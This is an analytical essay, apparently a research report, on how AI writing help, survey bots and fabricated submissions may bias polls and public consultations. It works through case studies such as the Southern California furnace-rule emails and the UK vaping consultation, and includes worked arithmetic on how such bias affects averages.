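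Two errors had partly cancelled out. The genuine respondents included too many Harris voters, while the least attentive disproportionately said they had voted for Trump. When Mercer removed the people who had made false claims, Harris moved three points ahead, which made the estimate worse. Mercer suspects that careless respondents name whoever won. In an earlier study that asked about the 2020 election, respondents who answered "yes" to almost everything favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points. Removing AI answers could likewise make a pollster's estimate worse if those answers had been offsetting another error in the sample.

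Nobody seems to have published a measurement of AI help in probability panels or in election polls that use random samples. The main argument that it is rare is based on incentives. In Pew Research Center's May 2026 *Q&A* on polling, Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's vice president of methods, calculated that someone with five fake accounts could earn $30,000 a month by completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day on each. Members of Pew's own panel, by contrast, take fewer than two surveys a month, earn about $11 for each, and can't open a second account.

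This is a convincing argument against large-scale fraud. It applies much less to a genuine panel member who wants help putting a view into words. Kennedy agrees that members could use AI. A retired builder who dislikes writing might ask ChatGPT to improve his answer for reasons unrelated to the $11.

Still, AI help with survey answers is probably less common among the general public than on Prolific. Pew found that 49 percent of American adults had ever used a chatbot, up from 33 percent in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). In Sehgal and colleagues' survey of Prolific workers, most of them British, 63 percent used ChatGPT every week. People who take surveys for a living also have more reason to save time. But chatbot use is spreading, so if the public's rate is low in 2026, it may not stay low.

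In telephone and face-to-face polls, a respondent would have to consult a chatbot while the interviewer waited. Few people are likely to do that, especially for a fixed-choice question that takes five seconds to answer. But switching to interviewers to keep AI out brings back the interviewer's influence on answers. In Pew's 2014 experiment, telephone and web results differed by an average of 5.5 percentage points. By comparison, if 1 percent of the answers to an online question came from AI and all of them were wrong, the percentage choosing any option would be off by at most one point.

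AI help is a minor source of error for most published polls at the rates of use measured so far. Polls mainly report fixed-choice answers, and half a percent of submissions is too few to change a national figure much. The risk is greatest when researchers draw conclusions from open-ended answers by paid volunteers, particularly answers about social groups or topics on which people have little to say.

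### Automated respondents

A program can also complete a survey with no person answering. These fabricated responses require different evidence than responses by people who use AI for help.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built such a program and calculated how many false responses it would take to change the apparent leader in a close election. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents, 10 to 52 false responses would have reversed the lead, and 55 to 97 would have moved the new result outside the margin of error.

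The number of false responses needed to reverse the lead is small because the polls were close. If one candidate is ahead by 20 people in a sample, 21 false supporters of the other candidate will reverse the lead, whether they come from a computer program or from people paid to click. A lead of that size is also well within ordinary sampling error, so a careful reader would already have treated it as a tie.

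The same interference in several polls would be more serious, because averaging the polls would not remove it. Westwood simulated an attack on five polls in a series of ten. Fewer than 30 false responses in each sample of 1,500 made a narrow lead in the average look like a statistical tie, and no single poll stood out.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier than getting into one unnoticed. Westwood's program completed questionnaires it was given. To corrupt a real poll, it would need an account with a believable history and would have to avoid suspicion over many surveys. They also complain that others can't check the results because Westwood withheld the program's code, although publishing it would have made misuse easier. Westwood acknowledges that false accounts could affect a poll only if they were selected for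 it, and that samples drawn from addresses or random telephone numbers are probably immune.

The available evidence on prevalence supports Rothschild and colleagues. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten recruitment platforms. Automated programs made up 11 to 16 percent of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 1 percent or less on the other platforms. The programs that the researchers detected behaved more like older bots than like programs built on language models. The quality of human answers varied between platforms by much more than AI of either kind could explain.

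Gordon works for Prolific, which benefits from a low estimate, and Rothschild used to advise it. A test also can't count programs it fails to detect. And even 1 percent could matter in a very close race. In a poll of 1,599 people it would be 16 responses, more than the 10 that could have reversed the closest of Westwood's polls. To reverse it, nearly all 16 would have to favour the same candidate. Someone who wants to influence an election has a reason to arrange that, unlike someone who runs bots to collect survey payments.

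## What has AI done to public comments and consultations?

Public comments are easier to distort than polls because anyone can submit one and agencies seldom check commenters' identities. The largest recent distortions came from a badly designed web form and fabricated responses, and nobody has shown that a language model wrote them. AI may have more influence on which arguments agencies hear, since their staff sometimes copy commenters' wording into the final rule.

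### What agencies must do with comments

US federal agencies make regulations through *notice-and-comment rulemaking*, a process set up by the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites anyone to send "data, views, or arguments", considers the comments and then issues a final version. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) explains that courts have interpreted the Act as requiring agencies to answer significant comments.

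Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that the Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Suppose 50,000 people write that a proposed pollution limit is too strict, and one engineer writes that the agency counted the same equipment twice in its cost estimate. The agency has to address the engineer's point, but it can answer the 50,000 comments in a single paragraph, whether people or an AI model wrote them.

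Officials and reporters still count comments. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read and answer comments for the government, think a high total can be a rough guide to support or opposition. A high total also attracts news coverage. State and local boards follow their own procedures, and some of their members are elected politicians who have good reason to care how many voters object.

### The count on regulations.gov

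In 2026, reporters said that a proposal by the White House budget office to change the rules for federal grants had drawn 500,000 comments. Regulations.gov, which collects comments for many federal agencies, displayed a total of 496,606, but the government had posted only 164,654.

*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes how such a gap could arise. Anyone who uploaded a file could tick a box saying it held several people's comments, and then had to enter how many people it represented. The website accepted any number up to 999,999 and added it to the displayed total. Marcum and Haddad tried this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, and the total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

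The General Services Administration, which runs the website, removed the question in September 2026. It also relabeled the total to say that it includes unpublished submissions, but left the old totals in place. A maintenance order for one Airbus model, for example, still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted.

Marcum and Haddad treat 164,654 as the true number of comments on the grants proposal. That figure is probably close, but agencies don't post everything they receive. The EPA, for example, posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. One of its rules shows 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted, although the comment period ended after the website removed the question.

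People could exploit this flaw without AI, just by typing a number into a box. Rising totals are also weak evidence of AI use because they began rising long before ChatGPT. Marcum and Paine found that agencies posted an average of 279,000 comments a year on proposed rules between 2008 and 2015, and 1.52 million a year between 2016 and 2025. A small number of proposals attracted most of the comments, usually because someone had organised a campaign.

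### How many commenters use AI?

The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports one of the few measurements of uptake in public comments. The institute, a think tank, ran all 144 comments from two Federal Communications Commission proceedings through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classed 131 of them, or 91 percent, as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. The other 11 contained some signs of AI. (Claude wrote the institute's post about these results, as the post cheerfully admits.)

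One of the 11 came from Embratel, a satellite company. Pangram found almost no AI in the first seven passages, which covered topics such as the company's background and foreign ownership. It scored most of the later passages above 50 percent, and a list of proposals about reporting satellites' positions scored highest. The institute suggests that lawyers wrote the core of the document and used AI for the routine parts. Alternatively, the detector may have misclassified routine legal prose as AI writing.

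This sample is weak evidence about ordinary residents, because most of the comments came from companies, trade associations and advocacy groups, which can pay someone to write for them. Neither proceeding attracted a mass campaign, where AI writing is most likely. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that large volumes of comments on energy projects and environmental rules were "often generated with the help of automation tools and artificial intelligence", but the quoted passage doesn't give a percentage.

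British councils and other public bodies say they are receiving more and longer complaints, and many staff blame chatbots, according to TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer*. These are impressions from people with heavy workloads, and they don't measure how many complainants use chatbots. A complaint also differs from a letter about policy. If a resident complains that the council mishandled her housing application, the council has to look into it, but nobody counts the complaint as public opinion. No one seems to have published a count of AI-assisted letters to MPs or councillors about policy.

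Some services submit comments as well as helping to write them. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* mentions a British service that lets a person register an objection to housing projects and then automatically sends it to every project under review. Even if every objection is sincere, a resident whose view is sent to 40 projects will count for far more in the totals than neighbours who write about only the one on their street. Checking the texts for drift would not reveal this composition effect.

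### The emails in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules meant to encourage people to replace gas furnaces and water heaters with electric ones. The rules would have set manufacturers targets for electric models, rising from 30 percent of sales in 2027 to 90 percent by 2036, and charged them a fee for each gas model. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. After receiving more than 20,000 emails against them, the board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

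Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

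CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. If every email was genuine, about 4 percent of the people contacted agreed to send one.

The agency's staff tried to check by contacting 172 people whose names were on the emails, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent an email and three said they knew nothing about it.

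Five replies are too few to establish that 60 percent of the emails were fabricated. Even if the five people were a random sample of everyone named as a sender, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 percent. They were not a random sample, because they chose to reply. Someone who discovers that a stranger has used their name has a strong reason to write back, whereas someone who sent the email may see no need to, which would make forgeries look more common than they were. Some people may also have forgotten clicking "send" on a campaign page months earlier, which would have the same effect. The error could go the other way if many of the forged emails carried old addresses that nobody reads.

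Without assumptions about the 167 people who didn't reply, the replies show only that between three and 170 of the 172 had no knowledge of their email. The agency correctly said it could not draw a definitive conclusion. It would have learned much more by phoning 50 people and calling back until 40 had answered.

Other details were also suspicious. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several emails appeared to be from different people but came from the same CiviClick address. The shared address is weaker evidence than it seems, because a campaign company might send emails that way for people who had agreed to it.

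It is also unclear whether AI wrote the emails. Clevinger later denied that CiviClick had used AI in this campaign, but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doubts the denial. Planning Magazine reported in 2026 that the agency had not definitively concluded that AI had generated the comments.

For anyone counting opinions, consent matters more than who wrote the words. If CiviClick sent a letter in the name of someone who knew nothing about it, the letter was a fabricated response even if a human wrote it. A resident who read an AI-written letter, agreed with it and sent it was giving her own opinion, though the text may not have matched her view exactly.

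People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick's platform "made the ultimate difference", but consultants have an interest in saying so. *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, offers better evidence because it draws on watching the board members explain their votes. It reports that many of them cited concerned citizens, and that one who voted no said some constituents were "ready to run him out of town".

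The board had other reasons to hesitate. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups that opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. About 250 people also took part in the meeting, many of them worried about the cost of new appliances. The rules would have passed seven to five if two members had switched sides, so the emails could have been decisive. But the record doesn't show how much the emails influenced the vote compared with these other pressures.

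Advocates had asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, but no formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the case in the spring of 2026. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* describes a similar request from 22 state and local officials. No prosecutor seems to have announced an investigation since.

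The officials' letter also covered a campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the evidence of forgery is stronger. A business-backed group used a platform called Speak4 to email board members at the regional air agency about air pollution rules. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten of the emails were sent in people's names without their consent. Speak4 advertises AI features, but again that doesn't establish that AI wrote these emails. In North Carolina, two county commissioners discovered a similar problem when they replied to emails that CiviClick had helped produce in support of a gas pipeline. The supposed senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about.

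### The British vaping consultation

In October 2023 the UK government asked for views on its plans to create a "smokefree generation" and reduce vaping among young people. One proposal was to restrict the sale of disposable vapes. The Department of Health and Social Care received 118,756 responses and judged that 90,835 of them, or 76 percent, were fraudulent.

The fraudulent responses would have reversed the result on disposable vapes. Of all responses, 81.3 percent opposed the restrictions, but once the fraudulent ones were removed, 79.6 percent of the remaining 27,921 supported them. These figures come from a 2026 study in *Tobacco Control* by Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) summarises the study in detail.

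About 22,200 of the remaining respondents supported the restrictions. If all the others opposed them, roughly 16,500 fake objections would have been enough to produce a tie, and the bots sent more than five times that many.

All but two of the fraudulent responses contained answers to only three questions, and more than 99.9 percent of those responses opposed the restrictions. The department also said that fraudulent responses often came in rapid bursts from a small number of internet addresses, and that their data did not fit the path a person would take through the online form. The mismatch with the form is the most convincing evidence of fraud, because supporters of a real campaign could also submit thousands of identical answers but would still have to click through the form.

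Maani and Gilmore couldn't check the department's work because it refused to release the technical data, so they don't know how many genuine responses it removed or how many fake ones it missed. They say the pattern suggests a coordinated campaign, but they could not establish who was behind it. The University of Bath's press release, *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), describes the responses as bot-generated and doesn't mention AI.

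The claim that AI was involved comes from the Guardian, which called the responses "AI bots". According to Bot Mutiny, the study doesn't identify the technology that produced them. The fraudulent responses contained only multiple-choice answers, so there was no text for a language model to write. A simple script that submitted the same form repeatedly would have been enough. There is no evidence that anyone used an AI model to write such a script or fill in the form, though it is possible.

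The false result never became official. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* gives the total as nearly 28,000 responses, and the Welsh minister Lynne Neagle gave the exact figure as 27,921. The ban on disposable vapes went ahead. The department says its controls worked, which seems fair for this attack but is less reassuring about a future attack in which each fake respondent fills in the whole form and writes a different paragraph.

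### When form letters stop looking alike

Campaigns supplied people with text long before language models existed. In an earlier British consultation, on plain packaging for tobacco, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses came from campaigns. In an Australian consultation, 26 percent of individual vape users' submissions contained wording from an industry template, according to a study described in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023).

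An agency can easily recognise template letters, group thousands of them, answer their shared argument once and record how many people signed. The signers may be sincere, but the agency can tell that they did not each write a letter. CiviClick's website advertises AI help with custom letters as an alternative to repetitive ones. If 20,000 people agree to send a letter opposing a proposal and an AI model words each one differently, the agency may think that each person worked out their own argument. The count of opponents is still correct, but an official who takes effort as a sign of strong feeling will overestimate how much they care.

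Varied wording also makes fabricated responses harder to detect. Anti-smoking campaigners and their opponents disagree about whether such responses have already been submitted to consultations in the European Union. Génération Sans Tabac's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* accuses manufacturers of manipulating an official consultation with automatically generated responses. An opinion piece in The Critic, a British magazine, rejects a claim that bots swamped a consultation on tobacco taxes. It cites Clearing The Air, a website about less harmful alternatives to smoking, whose analysis found little repeated text and no suspicious bursts of submissions.

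That analysis is reasonable evidence against simple bots that paste the same paragraph. It can't rule out someone using a language model, who could easily word each response differently and send them at ordinary intervals. But thousands of real people would also be expected to write different responses, so the lack of repetition isn't evidence that AI was involved either.

### What agencies take from comments

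*DOCKET*, which Spangher and colleagues published in November 2026, is the largest study of what happens to comments after people send them. It covers 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026. About 25 million of the comments concern the FCC's 2017 plan to repeal net neutrality, and many of those came from mass campaigns. To keep such campaigns from dominating the analysis, the researchers grouped near-identical comments and studied one from each group. They then used AI models to match claims in the comments to specific parts of the proposed and final rules.

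Agencies sometimes adopted commenters' words. When an agency rewrote part of a rule, 10.8 percent of the comments matched to that part contained wording that appeared in the new version. For parts the agency added, the figure was 26 percent. In another 12 to 32 percent of cases, the agency adopted the substance of a comment in its own words.

These percentages cover only comments on parts of a rule that the agency changed or added. Where the researchers could compare the proposed and final versions, agencies kept about 80,000 provisions unchanged, dropped about 70,000 and rewrote only about 12,500, so the share of all comments that end up in a rule must be much smaller. Matching words also don't prove that a comment caused the change, since several commenters may suggest the same phrase, or the agency may already have planned the change. When people checked a sample of these matches, they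 agreed with the AI model in 80 percent of cases.

Still, agencies adopted the wording of 74 percent of the matched comments they said they agreed with, compared with 2.6 percent of those they disagreed with. That gap is hard to explain as coincidence. An AI assistant could therefore influence a regulation without changing the count of supporters and opponents. If it leads many commenters to suggest the same technical amendment, some of the amendment's wording may become law.

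### What models suggest when nobody gives them a position

Spangher and colleagues also used their benchmark, *DOCKETBench*, to compare AI models' answers with human comments on 558 proposed rules. They asked five models how each rule should change, and only 18 to 30 percent of the claims in the models' answers matched one made by a human commenter. GPT-5 had the lowest share and Llama 3.3, an older Meta model, the highest.

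A claim that nobody else made is not necessarily a bad one. An agency might welcome an objection that every human commenter had missed. The more worrying result is the kind of claim that models tended to make, which the researchers compared for GPT-5-mini:

| Type of claim | Human commenters (%) | GPT-5-mini (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommends modifying the proposal | 43.8 | 85.9 |
| Makes a procedural argument | 15.7 | 60.3 |
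| Appeals to values | 26.6 | 4.5 |
| Draws on experience | 5.8 | 0.8 |

In *DOCKETBench*, people opposed a proposal outright in 30.4 percent of their claims, and the models did so in 5.1 percent. The models were given a proposed rule and a request for feedback, but no person's view to express, so this result does not necessarily contradict the extremity shift that Röttger and colleagues found. A resident who pastes a proposal into a chatbot and asks what to say about it may get sensible amendments to a rule she would have opposed if she had thought about it first.

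The models' output also agreed with some groups more often than others. The researchers checked for agreement wherever a model and a human commenter made a point about the same thing. GPT-4o-mini agreed with government commenters 68 percent of the time and with labour unions 38 percent. Four of the five models agreed least with unions. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, which agreed with industry 68 percent of the time and with unions 61 percent.

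Some of this may reflect how unpopular the unions' positions were. Spangher and colleagues say that other human commenters also agreed with unions less than with any other group, though the models agreed with them even less. The topics differed too. Safety was the unions' most common concern but made up only 6 percent of the models' claims.

Telling a model to write as a union changed the side it took more than its arguments, which were still mainly about procedure and costs. Someone who states her position may therefore get a letter that takes her side for reasons that aren't hers. Readers who rate the letter's position from 0 to 100 could place it exactly where she placed herself, but an agency that wanted to know why unions or residents object would still get the wrong answer. US law requires the agency to respond to the reasons commenters give.

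*DOCKETBench* didn't test letters written for real people, so it can't show how often this happens. A nurse who tells a chatbot about the staffing problems on her ward gives it the experience that the models in the benchmark lacked. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and the researchers ran it with little reasoning time. Its matching share rose from 18.1 to 24.7 percent when they gave it facts from other public comments, which suggests that it mostly lacked information. An assistant that searches the web before writing might do better.

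### Who gets to take part

Some people would not comment at all without help from AI. A cleaner who works nights and writes English with difficulty may know more about a proposed bus timetable than anyone on the council. The planner Kelly Hickler told Planning Magazine that online comments already make it easier for shift workers, carers and people with disabilities to take part. An AI assistant could help the same groups write those comments.

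Levine (2026), in *A chatbot for civic action*, argues that groups need documents such as agendas, budgets and recruitment messages to organise, and that teaching millions of adults to write them is unrealistic. He advised a team of students at Tufts University who built Sage, a chatbot that helps people affected by wildfires produce these documents and work with their neighbours. It also encourages them to stop using the chatbot and talk to other people. Levine doesn't report whether Sage has led more people to take part, so his account is more an argument for trying such tools than evidence that they work.

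AI could also narrow the gap between residents and professionals. In *DOCKET*, law firms mostly made legal arguments and companies mostly made economic ones, the kinds agencies find hardest to ignore. Fewer than one in ten comments from individuals were technical. A chatbot can explain a proposed rule and help a resident connect her complaint to the relevant paragraph. But if it replaces her account of living beside a refinery with an argument about procedure, the agency gains little, because law firms and companies already make plenty of such arguments.

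The main objection to AI-generated comments is that the effort people put into commenting helps show how much they care about an issue. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, told Planning Magazine that public engagement depends on people having to make some effort to give their opinion. He asked how a mayor is supposed to know what really matters to people if AI reduces that effort to nothing. Cabaldon has introduced a bill that would let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments.

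The effort people put into commenting partly reflects how strongly they feel, but it also depends on how much free time they have and how easily they write. The people who spoke at the housing meetings that Einstein, Palmer and Glick studied had made a considerable effort, but they were still a poor guide to what their communities wanted. Lowering the effort could make commenters more representative if people who now stay silent begin to write, or less representative if organised campaigns benefit most. Nobody seems to have compared the commenters on similar proposals with and without AI help, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

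Fabricated comments also harm genuine commenters. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club warned in Planning Magazine that the more AI comments agencies receive, the less credible all comments will become, and that new checks will discourage people from writing. A cleaner who needed an AI assistant to write her comment could then face an identity check before submitting it, and an official might suspect that she isn't a real person.

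## How large is the bias in a published figure?

AI help can make the measured positions of hundreds of texts wrong and still leave their average almost right, because errors on the two sides of an issue offset each other. They offset less if assistants lean towards one side, or if one side uses assistants more. Even then, the error in the average may be much smaller than the error from one side writing in twice as often as the other.

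### From single texts to an average

Suppose the city sorts the comments on its congestion charge into groups, such as supporters and opponents. One group sends a share *s* of all the comments. Its members used AI help for a fraction *u* of their comments (the group's uptake), and the help moved those texts by *d* points on average. The group's other texts did not move. The group therefore changes the overall average by s × u × d, and adding up the groups gives the total error:

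bias in the average = Σ (s × u × d)

Drift towards support counts as positive and drift towards opposition as negative.

The *d* in this formula is the average drift among texts that people chose to write with AI help, which may differ from the average in an experiment where everyone had to use it. Röttger and colleagues found that AI help changed readers' impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weakest. Writers whose own paragraphs ranked at the 10th percentile for apparent confidence gained 18.3 points on that measure, while those at the 90th percentile gained 2.6. If the people who use assistants are mostly those who find writing hard, the drift in real comments could be larger than the experimental average.

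The meaning of the result also depends on the benchmark. The British experiment measured its 4.5-point extremity shift against text written without AI. Putting that shift into the formula therefore gives the difference between the published average and the one the city would have published without AI, not the difference between the published average and the opinions the writers hold.

### A worked example

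The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates for any real consultation. Of the comments the city receives, 55 percent favour the charge and 45 percent oppose it. Readers place each comment on a scale from 0 to 100. People on both sides used AI help for 34 percent of their comments.

That uptake rate is deliberately high, because it is the share of Prolific users who had ever used AI on an open-ended question, not the share of answers written with it. A rate that high is still possible. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in over a third of the web pages in its July 2026 sample that were published after ChatGPT's release. But the rate was about ten times higher on .com sites than on .gov sites, so the overall rate is a poor guide to any particular kind of writing.

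An extremity shift of 4.5 points moves supporters' texts up and opponents' texts down:

(0.55 × 0.34 × 4.5) − (0.45 × 0.34 × 4.5) = 0.84 − 0.69 = 0.15

More than a third of the texts are off by 4.5 points, but the average is off by only 0.15 because most of the errors cancel. If the assistant instead moved all of those texts 4.5 points towards support, no errors would cancel and the average would rise by 0.34 × 4.5 = 1.53 points, about ten times as much. The second calculation uses 4.5 only for comparison, since no experiment has measured a directional shift of that size in ordinary use.

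Unequal uptake falls between the two. If supporters used AI help for 50 percent of their comments and opponents for 18 percent, an extremity shift would move the average by

(0.55 × 0.50 × 4.5) − (0.45 × 0.18 × 4.5) = 1.24 − 0.36 = 0.87

Overall uptake in this case is about 36 percent, only slightly higher than before. An analyst who knew only the overall rate would calculate an error of 0.16 and miss most of the actual error. Nobody seems to have measured uptake separately for the two sides of a political issue, so the 50 and 18 percent figures are invented.

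When uptake is equal on both sides, the error from an extremity shift is uptake × shift × the larger side's lead. The lead here is 10 percentage points. In a consultation where 90 percent of comments are opposed, the lead is 80 points, and the same shift moves the average by 1.2 points towards opposition. This error is larger but perhaps less harmful, because it exaggerates a real majority.

The 4.5 points may also be twice the distance from the midpoint, which would halve the errors of 0.15 and 0.87 to 0.08 and 0.44.

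### What the average hides

Suppose supporters' unaided texts are spread evenly between 50 and 100, and opponents' between 0 and 50. The city calls a text neutral if it scores between 40 and 60, and calls the view strong if the score is below 20 or above 80. The table applies the same shifts to this invented population, ignoring the small complication that scores can't go above 100 or below 0.

| Effect of AI help | Average | In favour (%) | Strong views (%) | Neutral (%) |
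| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.5 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| Extremity shift, equal uptake | 52.7 | 55.0 | 43.1 | 16.9 |
| Extremity shift, 50% and 18% uptake | 53.4 | 55.0 | 43.2 | 16.8 |
| Directional shift, equal uptake | 54.0 | 56.4 | 40.3 | 19.7 |

With equal uptake, an extremity shift removes 15 percent of the neutral comments and raises the standard deviation of opinion from 28.8 points to about 30, while the average barely moves. The percentage in favour does not change, because the shift never moves anyone across the midpoint. A newspaper would therefore be right to report that "55 percent support the charge" but wrong to report that "43 percent feel strongly about it".

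The directional shift, by contrast, changes the average and the percentage in favour but hardly changes the share with strong views, because the texts that become strongly supportive roughly offset the strongly opposed texts that become milder.

A small shift changes the category only of comments that are already close to a cut-off. A comment at 78 moves to 82.5 and becomes a strong view, while one at 65 moves to 69.5 and stays in the same category. The effect therefore depends on how many comments are just below the cut-off. In the invented population, each point on the supporters' side of the scale holds 1.1 percent of the comments, so 1.1 × 4.5 × 0.34, or about 1.7 percent of all comments, cross the cut-off at 80. If a fifth of all comments were in the 4.5 points below it, 6.8 percent would cross.

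A uniform shift is a simplification. If extremity follows the same pattern as confidence, lukewarm texts move by more than 4.5 points and firm ones by less, so the neutral category would empty faster than in the table and the strong categories would fill more slowly.

The neutral share could also rise. In the money-and-happiness study by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy AI users wrote neutral essays 68.9 percent more often than people working alone. If that applied to every AI-assisted comment in the example, 33.8 percent of those comments would be neutral and the overall neutral share would rise from 20 to 24.7 percent. If the extra neutral texts came from both sides in proportion, the average would fall by about 0.14 points. The city could thus publish a neutral share of 25 or 17 percent with almost the same average, 52.4 or 52.7.

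The evidence for this rise is weaker, and it applies only to heavy users. Essays by light users of the model looked much like unaided ones. If half of the AI-assisted comments came from light users, as in that study, the neutral share would rise by about 2.3 points instead of 4.7.

### When one side writes more often

A composition effect can produce a much larger error without changing any text. Suppose the city's residents are evenly split on the charge, but supporters send two comments for every one that opponents send. Supporters then account for 67 percent of the comments, an error of 17 percentage points. If residents instead favour the charge by 55 to 45 and opponents write twice as often, 62 percent of the comments oppose it, even though most residents support it.

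To include this in the formula, let *p* be a group's share of the population and *m* the average position of its unaided texts:

bias in the average = Σ (s − p) × m + Σ (s × u × d)

The first sum is the composition effect and the second is the drift. In the evenly split city, with supporters averaging 75 and opponents 25, the first sum is 0.167 × 75 − 0.167 × 25, or 8.3 points. That is more than five times the effect of the directional shift and over 50 times that of the extremity shift with equal uptake. If supporters wrote only about 13 percent more often than opponents, the average would move as far as it did under the directional shift.

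AI help could cause such a difference by making comments quicker to write. Suppose half of the supporters and 18 percent of the opponents in the 55–45 city use an assistant, and each of them sends two comments instead of one. Supporters' share of the comments rises to 61 percent, and the average rises by 2.9 points. The same gap in use moved the average by only 0.87 points when the assistants changed the wording of the texts rather than the number of comments. But it is not known whether AI help makes people comment more often or, if it does, which people.

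Fabricated responses also enter the first sum because they change each side's share of the total. In the British vaping consultation, counting them would have cut apparent support for restricting disposable vapes from about 80 percent to under 20 percent, a larger change than any plausible amount of drift could produce.

### Comparison with the margin of error

An election poll of about 1,000 people typically has a sampling margin of plus or minus 3 percentage points, according to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024). The 17-point composition effect is nearly six times that margin. The directional shift changed the percentage in favour by 1.4 points, less than half the margin, and the extremity shift didn't change that percentage at all.

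The 3-point margin applies to percentages near 50. For the neutral share in the example, the margin is about 2.5 points, so the 3.1-point error from the extremity shift exceeds it. For the average position, the margin depends on how widely opinions are spread, and is about 1.8 points with a standard deviation of 28.8. None of the drift errors in the average exceeds 1.8 points, but they can still make the margin misleading. When no one writes with AI help, a range of 1.8 points either side of the published average misses the true figure 5 percent of the time. The extremity shift with equal uptake barely changes that rate, but the rate rises to 16 percent with unequal uptake and 39 percent with the directional shift. In a poll of 10,000 people, the margin shrinks to about 0.6 points, and the directional shift makes the range miss almost every time.

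Pew estimates that the average total error in polls is already about twice what the published sampling margin implies, because some people can't be reached, refuse to answer or misreport their views. *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compares 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the election results and finds that about 23 percent missed by more than their theoretical margin, rather than the expected 5 percent. Some of those misses came from wrong guesses about who would vote, a problem that polls on issues such as a congestion charge don't have.

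Public comments have no valid sampling margin because commenters are not a random sample. For these comments, the 3 points give only a sense of scale.

### Why deliberately biased assistants give an upper case

Researchers have produced much larger drift than 4.5 points. In the social media experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, a one-sided assistant probably doubled the odds that a sentence took its side. If an assistant doubled the odds that a comment favours the charge, the favourable share of its users' comments would rise from 55 to 71 percent. At 34 percent uptake, the published percentage would rise by 5.4 points.

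The texts in that experiment moved by about half a standard deviation. In the worked example, a shift of that size would be about 14 points, which would raise the average by 4.8 points at 34 percent uptake.

These figures are a reasonable upper estimate for ordinary assistants because the researchers removed most of what normally limits a directional shift. They told the model which side to argue, whatever the user thought, whereas a resident who asks a commercial assistant for a letter against the congestion charge will almost always get one. They also gave everyone in a group suggestions for the same side, so there were no opposing shifts to cancel out.

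Science News warns that many people using the same biased model could shift a whole population's views. The arithmetic supports this if the model leans strongly, but the researchers instructed the model to lean that way. Their result isn't an upper limit either, since a company or government could give the same kind of instruction to a newer, more persuasive model.

Zero would be too low an assumption for the directional shift from ordinary assistants. When Chalkidis asked GPT 5.4 mini for equal numbers of texts on each side of five issues, the texts' average position was off-centre by the equivalent of about 3.5 to 12 points on a 0–100 scale. Spangher and colleagues also found that most of the models they tested agreed least with labour unions. A shift of 4.5 points is a plausible middle assumption, but it is still a guess because neither study measured drift from a real writer's opinion.

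### Laboratory drift and real drift

The drift in the British experiment was probably larger than it would be in real comments, partly because writers had nothing at stake and were assigned topics at random. They rated the issues' importance to them at a median of 65 out of 100. People who write to the city unprompted probably care more, and someone whose own text would already read as 95 has little room to become more extreme.

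Other features could make the bias larger. Many people give an assistant only a few notes, and the 7.4-point extremity shift for drafts made from so little would move the average in the worked example by 0.25 points with equal uptake. The experiment also left out people who can't write 100 words alone, and their drafts may shift the most.

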